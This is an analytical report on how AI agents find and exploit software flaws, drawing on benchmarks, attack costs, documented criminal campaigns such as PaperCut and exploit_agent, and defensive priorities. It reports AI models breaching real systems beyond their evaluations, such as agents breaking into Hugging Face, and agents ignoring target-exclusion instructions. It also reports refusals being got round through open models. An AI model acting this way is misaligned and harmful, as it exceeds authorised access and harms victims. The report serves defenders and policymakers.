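In the main test, GPT-5.5 triggered 27 of the 41 flaws but gained full control through none. It gained control through one when it used Codex. The other seven public models never gained control. Mythos Preview, which was not public, triggered 37 and gained control through 18. Counting crashes as exploits would have doubled Mythos Preview's score and made some public models that could not complete the attack look dangerous. In one case, Mythos Preview completed an attack by a route that Lee and the original exploit's author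 had privately dismissed as too complex to work reliably.

The standard defences in most modern software make this last part much harder. ExploitGym's main results come from tests with these defences off. When the researchers turned them on and repeated the successful attacks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The best agent's remaining successes covered only 5% of the benchmark's flaws.

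With V8's defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 9% of the V8 flaws in ExploitGym but 44% of those in ExploitBench. ExploitBench supplied the fix, allowed three tries and limited the agent's steps rather than its time. ExploitGym probably also includes flaws that nobody could exploit. When the researchers extended ExploitGym's time limit from two hours to six, Mythos Preview was still completing new exploits at the end. ExploitGym's low scores are therefore better read as a minimum than as a maximum for what agents can do.

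The rules for grading can change results as much as the tasks do. A rule that accepted any crash would have credited GPT-5.5 with 58 of SEC-bench Pro's 103 V8 flaws. Lee and colleagues found that 49 of those 58 crashes came from the intended flaw. CyberGym's stricter rule, under which the input must crash the old version and leave the repaired one running cleanly, would have credited 18. Some repaired versions still fail for other reasons, so the stricter rule rejects many correct answers and lowers the scores of strong agents the most.

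None of these tests had a live defender. An ExploitGym agent could reset its target after a failed attempt and try again, but on a real network a failed attempt may crash a server or alert someone. Lee and Brumley also did not test whether an exploit would work when the target's exact software version was uncertain, or whether it could get past security products. Leaving out defenders probably overstates how well attacks on known flaws would work more than it does for unknown flaws, because many security products detect published attacks by their patterns.

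These tests also cover only flaws in open-source software, because researchers need programs they can copy and run. CVE-Bench left out any flaw its developers could not reproduce. None of these benchmarks covers the commercial products whose flaws Mandiant saw attackers exploit most. An agent attacking such a product usually can't read its source code. That probably makes unknown flaws harder to find, but it also makes fixes harder to interpret, so the gap could widen or narrow.

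The tests also measured what models can do with their safeguards off. In ExploitGym, OpenAI's usual filters stopped GPT-5.5 in 88% of cases before it used any tools, and it made no progress towards an exploit in the rest. A criminal with an ordinary account would have had to get past those filters to obtain the scores in the table. Criminals can run open models without such filters, but the best open model in SEC-bench Pro, GLM-5, solved only 13 of the 344 tasks.

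### What a success costs

Attackers care about the cost of a working exploit as well as the success rate. Counting failed attempts, that cost is the average cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In the first test, GPT-4's attempts cost $3.52 each and 40% worked, which gives $8.80 per working exploit. The team's attempts without descriptions cost $4.39 each and 18% worked, which gives $24.40, or 2.8 times as much.

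For ExploitGym and ExploitBench, the figures below are the approximate total cost of the attempts divided by the number of flaws the model exploited.

| Test and model | What the agent knew | Result | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 2024 test, GPT-4 | Description | Working web attack | $8.80 |
| Follow-up, GPT-4 team | Nothing about the flaw | Working web attack | $24.40 |
| SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 | Type of flaw and files | Triggered flaw | $19.23 |
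| SEC-bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | Type of flaw and files | Triggered flaw | $71.58 |
| ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 | Description and triggering input | Code running, defences off | About $260 |
| ExploitBench, Mythos Preview | Description and fix | Code running, defences on | About $1,400 |

The later prices are higher because the targets are much harder, not because agents have become more expensive for the same work. The figures exclude researchers' time and the cost of finding real victims, and they depend on what each company charges for its model.

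The 2024 studies compared these prices with the cost of a human expert at $50 an hour. They assumed a known flaw would take half an hour, or $25, which is probably too low. Zhu and colleagues needed between five and 24 hours to set up each CVE-Bench application and reproduce its flaw, or $250 to $1,200 at the same rate. Part of that time went on preparing the test, but using an agent probably saved more money than the early studies suggested.

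A known flaw reaches fewer machines as owners install the fix, so how long attackers should prefer one depends partly on how much more an unknown flaw, or zero-day, costs. If a zero-day costs 2.8 times as much, a known flaw reaches more machines per dollar as long as more than 1/2.8, or 36%, of them remain unpatched. On the Qualys curve for 2025, the unpatched share falls to about 36% four weeks after CISA lists a flaw. After that, an attacker who cared only about machines reached per dollar would do better with a zero-day.

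The cost ratio of 2.8 comes from two studies of small web applications, which tested different agents on different flaws. The ratio could be much higher for well-tested software. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost about $500 per finding, if its several dozen findings numbered 40. GPT-5.5, given hints about where to look, triggered flaws in SEC-bench Pro for about $19 each. These figures give a ratio of 26, which is only an illustration because the models and programs differ. At that ratio, a known flaw would cost less per vulnerable machine until fewer than 4% of machines were unpatched, and on the Qualys curve 9% are still unpatched after a year.

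## What agents have done in real attacks

Investigators have described a few attacks in which criminals or spies used AI against real organisations. Some of these accounts include the kind of flaw the attackers used and how much of the work they left to AI. These accounts are the only direct evidence of which flaws attackers choose once they have agents. Unlike the tests, they also involve targets that somebody was trying to defend.

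### A zero-day that AI helped to develop

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that prominent criminals were planning together to attack many organisations at once. Google's analysts found that one of the criminals' exploits used a previously unreported flaw in a popular open-source program for managing computers through a web browser. The flaw let an attacker skip two-factor authentication, the second proof of identity required after the password. Google alerted the software's maker and thinks this may have stopped the criminals from using the exploit. Its report described no victims.

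Google has high confidence that an AI model helped the criminals find the flaw and write the exploit, though it doesn't think they used its Gemini model. The exploit contained long, textbook-style explanations and a severity score that a model had apparently made up. This is good evidence that a model wrote the exploit, but a person could have found the flaw first and then asked a model to write the code.

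Google's evidence that AI discovered the flaw is the type of mistake involved. A programmer had written an exception that contradicted the program's own login rules. Language models are good at noticing such errors, while automated tools that look for crashes miss them. But people who read code carefully also find them, so this part of the case is weaker.

The criminals planned to use the zero-day on many victims, as people who expect zero-days to become plentiful would predict. But it was less valuable than most, because an attacker also needed a valid password for each victim. The criminals therefore had less to lose by revealing it, and might have used it widely even if AI had not made a replacement easier to get.

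### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut NG and MF are programs that universities, companies and governments use to manage printing. On Thursday 27 August 2026, their maker announced that attackers were exploiting flaws in them and released an emergency patch. *PaperCut warns of hackers using printer management software flaw in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that a university's security team gave the company information that helped it reproduce the problem. The first patch was inadequate, so the company released a better one on Friday. According to *PaperCut Releases Emergency Patch for Exploited Zero-Day* (Kovacs, 2026), the flaws had no CVE identifier yet when the company warned its customers.

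The attacks before that Thursday were zero-day attacks. The agents arrived on Monday 31 August. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* attributes their campaign to an attacker who probably speaks Russian. GreyNoise, a security company that runs a network of sensors to attract attacks, had been tracking the attacker's internet address since early July, when it was used to attack several other makers' products, so this was probably not a beginner's first attempt.

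*AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the attacker used AI to develop an exploit on a private copy of PaperCut, and drew up lists of targets with an internet scanning service. Hundreds of agents then did most of the remaining work. The attacker went from an empty workspace to controlling a real victim's server in less than four hours.

The agents broke into at least 440 servers at 395 organisations in 48 countries. Because many agents worked at once, they broke into 11 organisations within 26 seconds. They took login credentials from 280 victims, but gained administrator rights over the whole network at only 12 organisations, about 3%. They gained those rights quickly, taking seven minutes after the break-in at an American high school and 144 minutes in the slowest case.

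More than half of the victims (204) were in education, which GreyNoise attributes to PaperCut's customer base rather than deliberate targeting. GreyNoise doesn't know what the attacker wanted. The attacker could use the stolen access for data theft or ransomware, or pass it to another group. If that group then deployed ransomware, investigators might record the first step as "prior compromise", and neither PaperCut nor AI would appear in the statistics.

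Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, a second investigation, concludes that AI mattered most because it reduced human effort, and that it added no new way of exploiting software. The attacker's system managed a list of more than 500 targets, could work on 200 at once and could retry failed attacks up to 100 times. Greig notes that ransomware gangs and an Iranian state group exploited an earlier PaperCut flaw in 2023, before such agents existed. PaperCut's customers would probably have faced a wave of attacks without the agents, but the agents let one attacker reach hundreds of them within days.

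The attacker had also listed 28 countries to avoid, but GreyNoise found victims in several of them, including Russia and China. GreyNoise thinks the agents did not follow their instructions. The system may instead have misidentified the country of some servers, since Blackpoint Cyber found that it filtered targets by their apparent location.

All 395 organisations count as attacked through known flaws, because a fix was available by 31 August. A study that counts flaws would still record zero-days, as with SharePoint in 2025. The known-flaw label may also wrongly suggest that the victims were careless. The better patch came out on a Friday, and the agents attacked the following Monday, a public holiday in England. The Qualys curve for 2025 shows about three quarters of machines still unpatched on the fourth day.

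Organisations that wait for a fully tested update would have waited longer. The Hacker News' *PaperCut Replaces Emergency Patches With Fixes for Two Actively Exploited Flaws* (2026) reports that PaperCut issued three emergency patches, which also had to deal with two regressions (faults that an update introduces), before it released tested versions on 10 September. Customers could protect themselves sooner by taking their servers off the public internet, as PaperCut had told them to do on the first day. This would also have protected those whose first patch didn't fully work.

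### From a published fix to an attack with nobody in between

The PaperCut attacker still had to pick the software and prepare the exploit. Google described a system in November, exploit_agent, that did both without human help once it was running. Riley reports that it was found on a server its operator had left exposed to the internet. The system used several language models to compare the code of popular web programs before and after each fix, infer the flaw, draft an exploit and launch it.

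According to Otto, Google considers this the first time that attackers have fully automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws. People still built the system, obtained access to the models and presumably decided which programs it should monitor, but nobody had to approve or carry out any step between the release of a fix and the attack.

Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) described an earlier attack as the first large one carried out without "substantial human intervention". Anthropic had discovered spies using its model to attack technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. This claim and Google's can both be true, because Google's is about an attack with no human intervention at all.

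The exposed server also held data stolen from victims, which is good evidence that the operator of exploit_agent broke into real websites. It is less clear how many of those break-ins were automatic. The server also held scripts for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from attacks that used no software flaw. Another script removed hidden access tools that rival attackers had installed. The operator evidently expected to find other intruders on the same websites, which suggests that many of the targets were poorly defended.

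Google did not name a group or a country. It thinks the operators speak Russian because of comments in the code, including one with instructions on where to enter the keys for the AI services. Such comments are easy to fake or copy from someone else, though there is no sign that this happened.

### Agents that work alongside people

In most of the other documented cases, people did more of the work. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a criminal who used Anthropic's coding program Claude Code and an agent called OpenClaw to improve and repair a scanning system. The system searched millions of targets for React2Shell, a 2025 flaw in software used to build websites. Its logs listed more than 900 successful break-ins.

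That is more than twice as many victims as in the PaperCut campaign, with much less autonomy. Attackers evidently don't need autonomous agents to attack on a large scale when a known flaw is common and an exploit for it works reliably. However, the criminal probably spent far longer on the attacks. The storage for stolen files dated back to September 2025, while the PaperCut attacker broke into a first victim's system within hours of starting.

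The scanner broke into whatever it could, but the criminal chose which break-ins to pursue, and concentrated on financial, cryptocurrency and retail companies. This is partial evidence on whether attackers will now bother with small victims, since many of the 900 may have lost only some passwords. The stolen material included tens of thousands of files of passwords and keys, and one tax advice firm lost clients' bank details and identity numbers.

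Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking attacker gave orders to an agent through a messaging app. The agent identified targets and their flaws, gathered exploit tools and started attacks without help, but the confirmed damage came from flaws the attacker exploited by hand. The campaign used seven flaws, which were probably already known, since the agent could collect tools for attacking them.

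Google has reported several intrusions in which attackers used open-source agent frameworks. In May it described a group with suspected links to China that used two frameworks, Hexstrike and Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a cybersecurity company's platform in East Asia. In November, Riley reports, Google described another intrusion, at an American aerospace organisation, where the attacker used a framework called CAIRN. The attacker who scanned organisations across Asia between late August and early October had modified another, PentAGI. In these cases the frameworks automated separate steps, and people connected them. Such scanning can find old flaws, weak settings and occasionally something new, so it doesn't clearly show whether agents threaten systems mostly through known flaws.

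The same is true of two cases that mainly show how much one person can now do. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a criminal who took over an organisation's cloud systems and used them to run a team of agents. Planning, building and carrying out a mass theft of credentials took less than six hours. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, with Taiwan's emergency services among the targets.

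### Known flaws in four cases out of five

The table includes the five cases for which the type of flaw is reasonably clear, in order of autonomy.

| Case | Kind of flaw | What AI did without people | Known victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-factor exploit, May 2026 | Zero-day | Little; it helped to develop the exploit | None |
| React2Shell campaign, April 2026 | Known | Little; it helped to improve the scanner | More than 900 |
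| Unit 42's Chinese-speaking attacker | Probably known | Found targets and started attacks | Some, through manual attacks |
| PaperCut campaign, August 2026 | Known for four days | Most of the work after the exploit and target lists were ready | 395 |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Known | Every step from the fix to the attack | Some |

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation used exposed credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. The table leaves out this incident because no criminal or spy was directing the agents.

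Attackers used known flaws in four of the five cases, and those four included all the known victims. In the two most autonomous cases, the attacks began soon after a fix became public. This fits Google's argument that published fixes are the more efficient starting point, and the NCSC's finding that agent frameworks have exploited familiar weaknesses. It also fits the controlled tests, in which most agents did better when given a description of the flaw.

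However, five cases are very few, and they are far from a random sample. If attackers with agents used zero-days in half their attacks, four or more of five randomly chosen attacks would still use known flaws 19% of the time.

### Attacks that are harder to see

Investigators learned much of what they know because attackers were careless. The operator of exploit_agent and the React2Shell criminal left their servers open, as the FortiGate attackers had earlier in the year. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit*, from the security company Hunt.io, draws on directories that the attacker left exposed. People who make this mistake are probably less skilled than average, and so less likely to have zero-days or to save them for important targets.

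Large attacks are also much easier to notice. Suppose each victim has a 1% chance of detecting an attack and reporting it to someone who recognises the use of AI. Investigators would then learn of a campaign with 395 victims 98% of the time, but of one with three victims only 3% of the time. If one campaign of the larger size used a known flaw and ten of the smaller size used zero-days, investigators would most likely hear only of the large one. Known flaws would still account for 395 of the 425 victims. Missing the other 30 would therefore distort a count of break-ins less than an estimate of harm, because those victims might include a ministry or a power company.

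Agents may widen this difference for now because current frameworks are so noisy. An attacker with a valuable zero-day has good reason not to run one inside a victim's network, but could still use AI privately to find the flaw and write the exploit, then carry out the break-in by hand.

Investigators would have difficulty recognising AI's part in a zero-day attack. In May, Google's main evidence of AI involvement was the textbook style of the code and an invented severity score, both of which a careful attacker could quickly remove. Some of the 22 exploited zero-days that Google counted in August may have come from AI without anyone knowing. A campaign run by hundreds of agents is harder to disguise, because its speed and repeated attempts are visible from outside.

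State-backed groups appear interested in both known and undiscovered flaws. Google's May report described a North Korean group, APT45, that sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Another group asked Gemini to help look for undiscovered flaws in routers and file-transfer software. Some attackers experimented with a collection of more than 85,000 past flaws, which can teach a model what to look for in new code. Google did not link any of this research to a successful break-in.

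Google could see the second group's requests because the group used Google's model. Anthropic discovered the 2025 espionage campaign the same way. Neither company would see an attacker who ran a downloaded model on private computers, and a state that had found a valuable zero-day would have good reason to do that. The PaperCut attacker already used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to The Hacker News.

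Other biases in public reporting favour zero-days. A small firm broken into through a two-year-old flaw may restore its files without asking whether the attacker used an agent. An AI-made zero-day is news, so a security company that finds one has a commercial reason to publish it. Many routine attacks through known flaws are therefore probably missing from public reports too.

Attacks that use zero-days may also take longer to discover. Mandiant found that the BRICKSTORM intruders stayed hidden for an average of 393 days. If spies used an agent's zero-day to enter a network on 1 June 2026 and stayed hidden that long, the victim would not find out until the end of June 2027.

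## What defenders and AI developers should put first

An organisation has to decide how to spend a limited budget, usually without knowing whether its next intruder will use a known flaw, a zero-day or a stolen password. It may not find out even afterwards. The best priorities also depend on who is setting them, because a dental practice can't repair the software it buys, and the software's developers often can't make the practice install an update.

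### Protection that works whatever the intruder used

Installing updates faster helps only once an update exists, but other measures help regardless of the type of flaw. An organisation can take services off the public internet if outsiders don't need to reach them. It can segment its network, dividing it so that an intruder in one part can't easily enter the rest. It can strengthen authentication, the way people prove their identity when they log in. It can also watch for intruders and keep backups for rebuilding damaged systems.

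| Measure | Against a known flaw | Against a zero-day | Against a stolen password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Closes the hole, if the fix arrives before the intruder | Does nothing until a fix exists | Does nothing |
| Fewer services on the internet | Puts the flaw out of direct reach | Puts the flaw out of direct reach | Removes login pages where a stranger could try the password |
| Segmentation | Limits how far the intruder gets | Limits how far the intruder gets | Helps less if the password works everywhere |
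| Strong authentication | Helps little if the flaw bypasses the login | Helps little if the flaw bypasses the login | Stops most attempts |
| Detection | Can often recognise a published attack | Has to notice what the intruder does next | Is difficult at first, because the login looks normal |
| Backups | Restore systems but not secrecy | Restore systems but not secrecy | Restore systems but not secrecy |

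How many break-ins each measure prevents depends on how attackers get in. Suppose 100 organisations suffer break-ins in roughly the proportions Mandiant found, with 24 through known flaws, eight through zero-days and 68 without a software flaw. Patching fast enough to stop two thirds of the attacks through known flaws would prevent 16 break-ins. Taking half of the affected services off the internet would also prevent 16 (12 through known flaws and four through zero-days), as well as some that relied on a stolen password. If zero-day break-ins rose to 40, fast patching would still prevent 16, but removing services would prevent 32.

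The success rates in this example are invented, and a shop can't take its own website offline. But some systems don't need to be on the internet, such as the French refrigeration panels.

The NCSC put this work first in its advice of 1 December. KBY Technologies reports that the agency told organisations to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it, and to know what remains online, maintain it, monitor it and be able to isolate it. The agency also suggested moving many systems behind a corporate VPN (virtual private network), which staff log in to before they can reach internal systems. Moving ten services behind a VPN means that one product needs urgent updates instead of ten, but a zero-day in the VPN could expose all ten services.

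Authentication should be a high priority because so many intruders simply log in. Martin reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The NCSC recommends passkeys, which replace a password with a secret key stored on the user's device, so there is no password to guess or reuse. Where passkeys aren't possible, it recommends a second proof of identity. Neither measure would help against a flaw that lets an attacker bypass the login.

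There is less evidence about segmentation. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) divided its simulated company network, Zero Energy, into corporate, management and research areas, and told AI models to take control of the research area. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of those OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Strong models can evidently cross such divisions, but AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that a mistake in a router's settings also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, so the result doesn't show how well correctly configured segmentation would have worked.

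The same test suggests that detection can help on a well-defended network. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6. Automated security software was running, but nobody was there to respond. A security team that noticed the activity in the first few hours could have disconnected the affected machines in time to stop the attack.

The owners of many real networks would have much less time. In the PaperCut campaign, agents took control of an American high school's network seven minutes after breaking in. No school has staff who can reliably act that fast, so its best chance is security software that automatically isolates a suspicious machine before anyone investigates. This is easier because today's agent frameworks are noisy, but Martin reports the NCSC's warning that future ones may be stealthier.

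### Deadlines of days or hours

Governments have shortened the deadlines for urgent updates. CISA's *BOD 26-04*, a binding order of 10 June 2026 to US civilian agencies, replaced a single rule for all listed flaws with priorities based on four questions: whether the machine is publicly accessible, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog, whether an attacker can automate every step of the attack, and whether a successful attacker gains partial or total control.

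An agency has three days to fix a flaw that gets the most serious answer to all four questions. It must also check whether anyone broke in before the fix, because the fix won't remove them. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell under the three-day limit and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade.

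CISA wants agencies to make time for the faster work by postponing the rest. CISA (2026) also told them to identify all their publicly exposed equipment, which they need to do to answer the first question. Agencies must start meeting the new timelines on 7 December 2026, according to FedRAMP (2026), the programme that certifies cloud services for federal use.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV catalog at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be common and doubts that more than 100 agencies can meet them yet. These deadlines could become even more common as agents improve, because the question about automation separates flaws well only while some attacks still need a person. If agents can carry out nearly all attacks, the answer will nearly always be yes, and agencies will have to sort flaws by exposure, known exploitation and the degree of control. FedRAMP already makes yes the default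 answer by requiring cloud providers to assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary.

Even three days may be too long. If CISA had listed the PaperCut flaws on the Thursday of the first patch, the deadline would have fallen on Sunday, one day before the agents attacked. A deadline counted from Friday's better patch would have fallen on the day of the attack. A flaw also can't meet all four criteria until it is in the KEV catalog, so the strictest deadline can't start until CISA knows somebody is using the flaw.

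The NCSC's advice to patch internet-facing systems within hours would have protected most PaperCut customers, but the agency can't penalise companies that ignore it. The Record reports that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, told organisations in the spring to prepare for a "patch wave". The agency recommended an "update by default" policy, and updating internet-facing machines first when staff are short, according to National Technology News' *NCSC urges organisations to prepare for ‘vulnerability patch wave’*.

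### When the update causes the outage

A company that installs an update within hours has little time to find out whether the update works. David Chismon of the NCSC doubts that defenders can automate as freely as attackers, because a defender's agent often has no clear sign of success, while an exploit either works or doesn't. Martin's examples are a patch that takes down the VPN and a firewall rule that stops part of the business from working.

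Such failures can be very large. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. Many customers had no chance to test the update because it installed itself.

A company can compare the risk of installing an update untested with the risk of delaying it for each machine. Suppose an urgent update has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $50,000, and a day of testing would catch four fifths of such faults. Testing then saves $800 on average. If the machine is open to the internet and attackers are rushing to use a new exploit, a day's delay might carry a 0.2% chance of a $1 million break-in, which costs $2,000 on average. If the machine is deep inside the network, the chance might be 0.01%, which costs $100 on average. The company should install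 the update at once on the first machine and test it before installing it on the second.

The figures are invented, but they show why a single deadline for every machine is hard to justify. They also omit a third choice: disconnecting the exposed service, testing the update and then reconnecting. FedRAMP's rules similarly allow a cloud provider to reduce a flaw's danger until attackers can no longer reach it over the internet or automate the attack.

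Chismon suggests that defenders keep pursuing automation but start with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise threat reports. He suggests judging other tasks by how much they could affect and how easily someone could reverse them. For example, an agent that wrongly rewrites the rules of a hospital's main firewall could do far more damage than one that wrongly isolates a single laptop, which is a small, reversible mistake.

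### The dispute over patch hygiene

The best argument for spending more on patching is that it addresses the attacks investigators see, using methods organisations already understand. Before the latest models appeared, the NCSC forecast that AI would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems by 2027.

The work may also be more manageable than the number of published flaws suggests. *Security Stagflation*, by Sean Atkinson, security chief at the Center for Internet Security, cites an analysis by FIRST, the association of incident response teams. In June, FIRST found that only about 7% of the flaws published in 2026 were in the KEV catalog or had an EPSS score above 10%, and that the number needing prompt attention had stayed nearly flat. FIRST was then forecasting about 66,000 new flaws for the year, and 7% of that is about 4,600. By mid-November the total had passed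 100,000, and 7% of that is 7,000, so the number needing prompt attention stayed flat only if the percentage kept falling.

The best argument against putting patching first is that it is already the most familiar part of security, and more of it doesn't address most break-ins. Organisations have been telling their staff to patch faster for decades. Atkinson, citing Mandiant's negative average time-to-exploit, considers "patch faster" an aspiration rather than a strategy. He wants companies to establish first whether a flaw affects them. A company can safely postpone an update if it doesn't run the faulty component, or if an attacker can't reach it.

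A postponed update is easy to forget, so Atkinson wants each postponement to have a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date, and to end automatically if attackers start using the flaw. A firm that can't keep an accurate list of its software would struggle to do this, and would be safer with automatic updates.

Keeping software patched and finding services to take offline both start with an inventory of what an organisation runs, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. For a typical firm with a forgotten server and weak passwords, an inventory is a better first purchase than a faster patching system. Once the firm knows which few machines are exposed, updating them within hours takes little work compared with updating everything within days.

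### Valuable targets and machines that can't take updates

A bank or ministry that already patches quickly should spend its next dollar on segmentation, detection and hard barriers between systems. Patching an hour faster won't stop an attacker with a zero-day, so the organisation has to assume that someone will eventually get in.

It also needs to keep records for much longer than 90 days. Otherwise, it probably couldn't trace how intruders as patient as those behind BRICKSTORM got in, and it might leave the same entry point open. Storing the records costs little compared with rebuilding a ministry's network twice.

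These organisations still can't neglect updates, since valuable targets attract ordinary criminals too. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, the GCSB, requires government agencies to install critical fixes on classified systems within two days, and to have a process for evaluating or testing updates. The GCSB accepts some risk of a faulty update on these systems in order to get them fixed quickly.

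Hospitals with old scanners and shops with old refrigeration controllers won't get updates for them. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC advises organisations to replace or remove any internet-facing system that they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already control it. Computer Weekly reports that the agency also warned in its spring guidance that patching alone wouldn't be enough for such systems.

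Replacing the machine may take years, so the owner can start by taking it off the internet, which takes an afternoon, and then change its password and move it to a separate part of the network. After that, the owner needs a way to run the equipment by hand. A supermarket that notices warm freezers within an hour can save most of its food even if it never learns how the attacker got in. Before buying equipment that will last 20 years, buyers can also ask how long the maker will supply updates, to avoid the same problem next time.

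### Too many reports and too few people to fix them

Software makers and maintainers can protect all their users at once, but many have more flaw reports than they can handle. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne of the NCSC as saying that Linux kernel developers had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in a month.

Volunteers can't hire people for this work as large companies can. If each of the 40 reports that the rclone project received in a month takes an hour to judge, and each of the 30 or so real problems takes three hours to fix, the total is about 130 hours, close to a full-time job. At the project's earlier rate of reports, the work would have taken a few hours a year.

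Some programmes that pay people for reporting flaws have closed or paused. Atkinson writes that curl ended its programme after a flood of poor and AI-assisted reports, though its developers still accept reports through other channels. HackerOne, which runs such programmes, stopped taking new submissions to its Internet Bug Bounty, which covers widely used open-source software, saying that flaws were being found faster than maintainers could fix them.

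Ending payments discourages junk reports and may save a small project from collapse. But it also gives skilled researchers less reason to look for flaws, and those who can no longer sell a flaw to the software's developers may sell it to someone else. It might be better to keep paying but require more from the sender, such as a test that reproduces the problem and a proposed fix, both of which AI has made easier to produce. Companies that search other people's code in bulk could also pay for checking the reports, since they choose how many to send.

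The public records that defenders rely on are under similar strain. The US standards agency NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity and affected products to CVE records. Its analysts did this for nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, about 45% more than in any earlier year, and still fell behind. Since April 2026 they have given priority to flaws in the KEV catalog, in software that the federal government uses, and in other critical software. Makers of other software should publish accurate details themselves, or customers' scanners may miss flaws in their products.

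AI can both find flaws and write fixes, but the fixes need checking. Researchers at Northwestern University gave AI agents 112 real security bugs from 84 open-source projects, then ran the agents' fixes against the tests the original developers wrote for their own fixes. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports that fixes by Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model tested, stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the developers' tests only about 61%.

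A fix can stop a crash by blocking only the input that caused it, which leaves the flaw in place. The Northwestern researchers consider such a fix worse than none, because people stop looking for a problem they believe they have solved. At these rates, if AI wrote fixes for all 4,458 reported flaws still waiting in Anthropic's open-source count, about 1,300 of those fixes would stop the crash but fail the developers' tests.

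Some of those 1,300 would be safe from attack but unusable for other reasons. In one PHP example, the faulty fix rejected unusual inputs that the program was supposed to accept. The tests can also fail a good fix, as when an agent's own test clashed with the developers' file and the benchmark recorded a failure. The 61% is therefore a rough measure of security, but a good reason to have someone who knows the program review each fix before release.

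Telling the agents how to build and test the code also raised their success rate on C and C++ programs by 20 percentage points. A maintainer could write such instructions once and reuse them for every fix an agent proposes.

Once a good fix exists, the most useful thing the maker can do may be to install it for customers. Automatic updates protect customers who never read security announcements, including the owners of forgotten machines. The NCSC encourages hot patching, which changes a program without restarting it, avoiding one common reason for delay. Makers can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a small share of machines first and pausing if those machines fail. Each delay gives attackers time to study the fix, so for an urgent flaw the first stage should probably last only hours.

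### What the AI companies' thresholds measure

AI companies decide how carefully to guard a model using thresholds, which describe abilities that would make the model dangerous without extra safeguards. OpenAI defines its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework and Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The companies revise these documents often. The definitions below date from 2025, before the strongest models of 2026, and may differ from the current ones.

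| Policy | Cyber ability that counts | Finding new flaws | Attacks through known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" level, April 2025 | Removing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Included | Included, most clearly against hardened targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" level, April 2025 | Producing zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help, or carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal | Central | Only as part of a novel attack |
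| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | Included if the harm is severe | Included if the harm is severe |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No formal threshold; the company planned to study help with sophisticated, destructive attacks | Named as an example | Not named |

OpenAI's lower level covers both sides of the dispute, but its emphasis on reasonably hardened targets could lead testers to overlook attacks on neglected ones. The PaperCut agents rarely took over a whole network, yet they broke into hundreds of organisations. A model that failed every test against a hardened network could still run a campaign like that. Such a campaign would not reach OpenAI's higher level, which is about exceptional skill.

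Google DeepMind's definition avoids this problem by counting harm, whatever flaw causes it. But harm is hard to measure before release, because testers would have to predict how many attackers would use the model, which victims they would choose and what they would have done without it. Thousands of small break-ins might add up to severe harm even though none looks like a high-impact attack. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had a simpler threshold: whether a model could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations.

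Anthropic's examples in 2025 included chains of zero-day exploits and large, hard-to-detect intrusions. Those examples would identify a model like Mythos Preview, but they fit less well with the agent frameworks the NCSC described, which are noisy and use familiar weaknesses.

AISI's Zero Energy test doesn't separate the two dangers either. AISI planted no flaw and reports that the models did original research, but the machines lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. A better set of tests would give a model the same kind of target with and without recent fixes, and with and without a description of what those fixes repaired. It would also measure the cost per successful break-in, because a cheap attack that works on one company in 50 may do more harm than an expensive one that works on nearly all.

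### Whether holding back the best models helps

Restricting a model helps only if attackers can't get the same result elsewhere, and for easy known flaws they often can. When Anthropic's model refused to exploit the OCaml flaw, an open-weight Chinese model did it in under a minute. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can't monitor how people use it, block an account or take the model back.

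Restrictions have given defenders more time on hard targets. Mythos Preview did far better than any public model in ExploitBench, so keeping it from general release withheld an ability that most attackers could not have gotten from a public model that spring.

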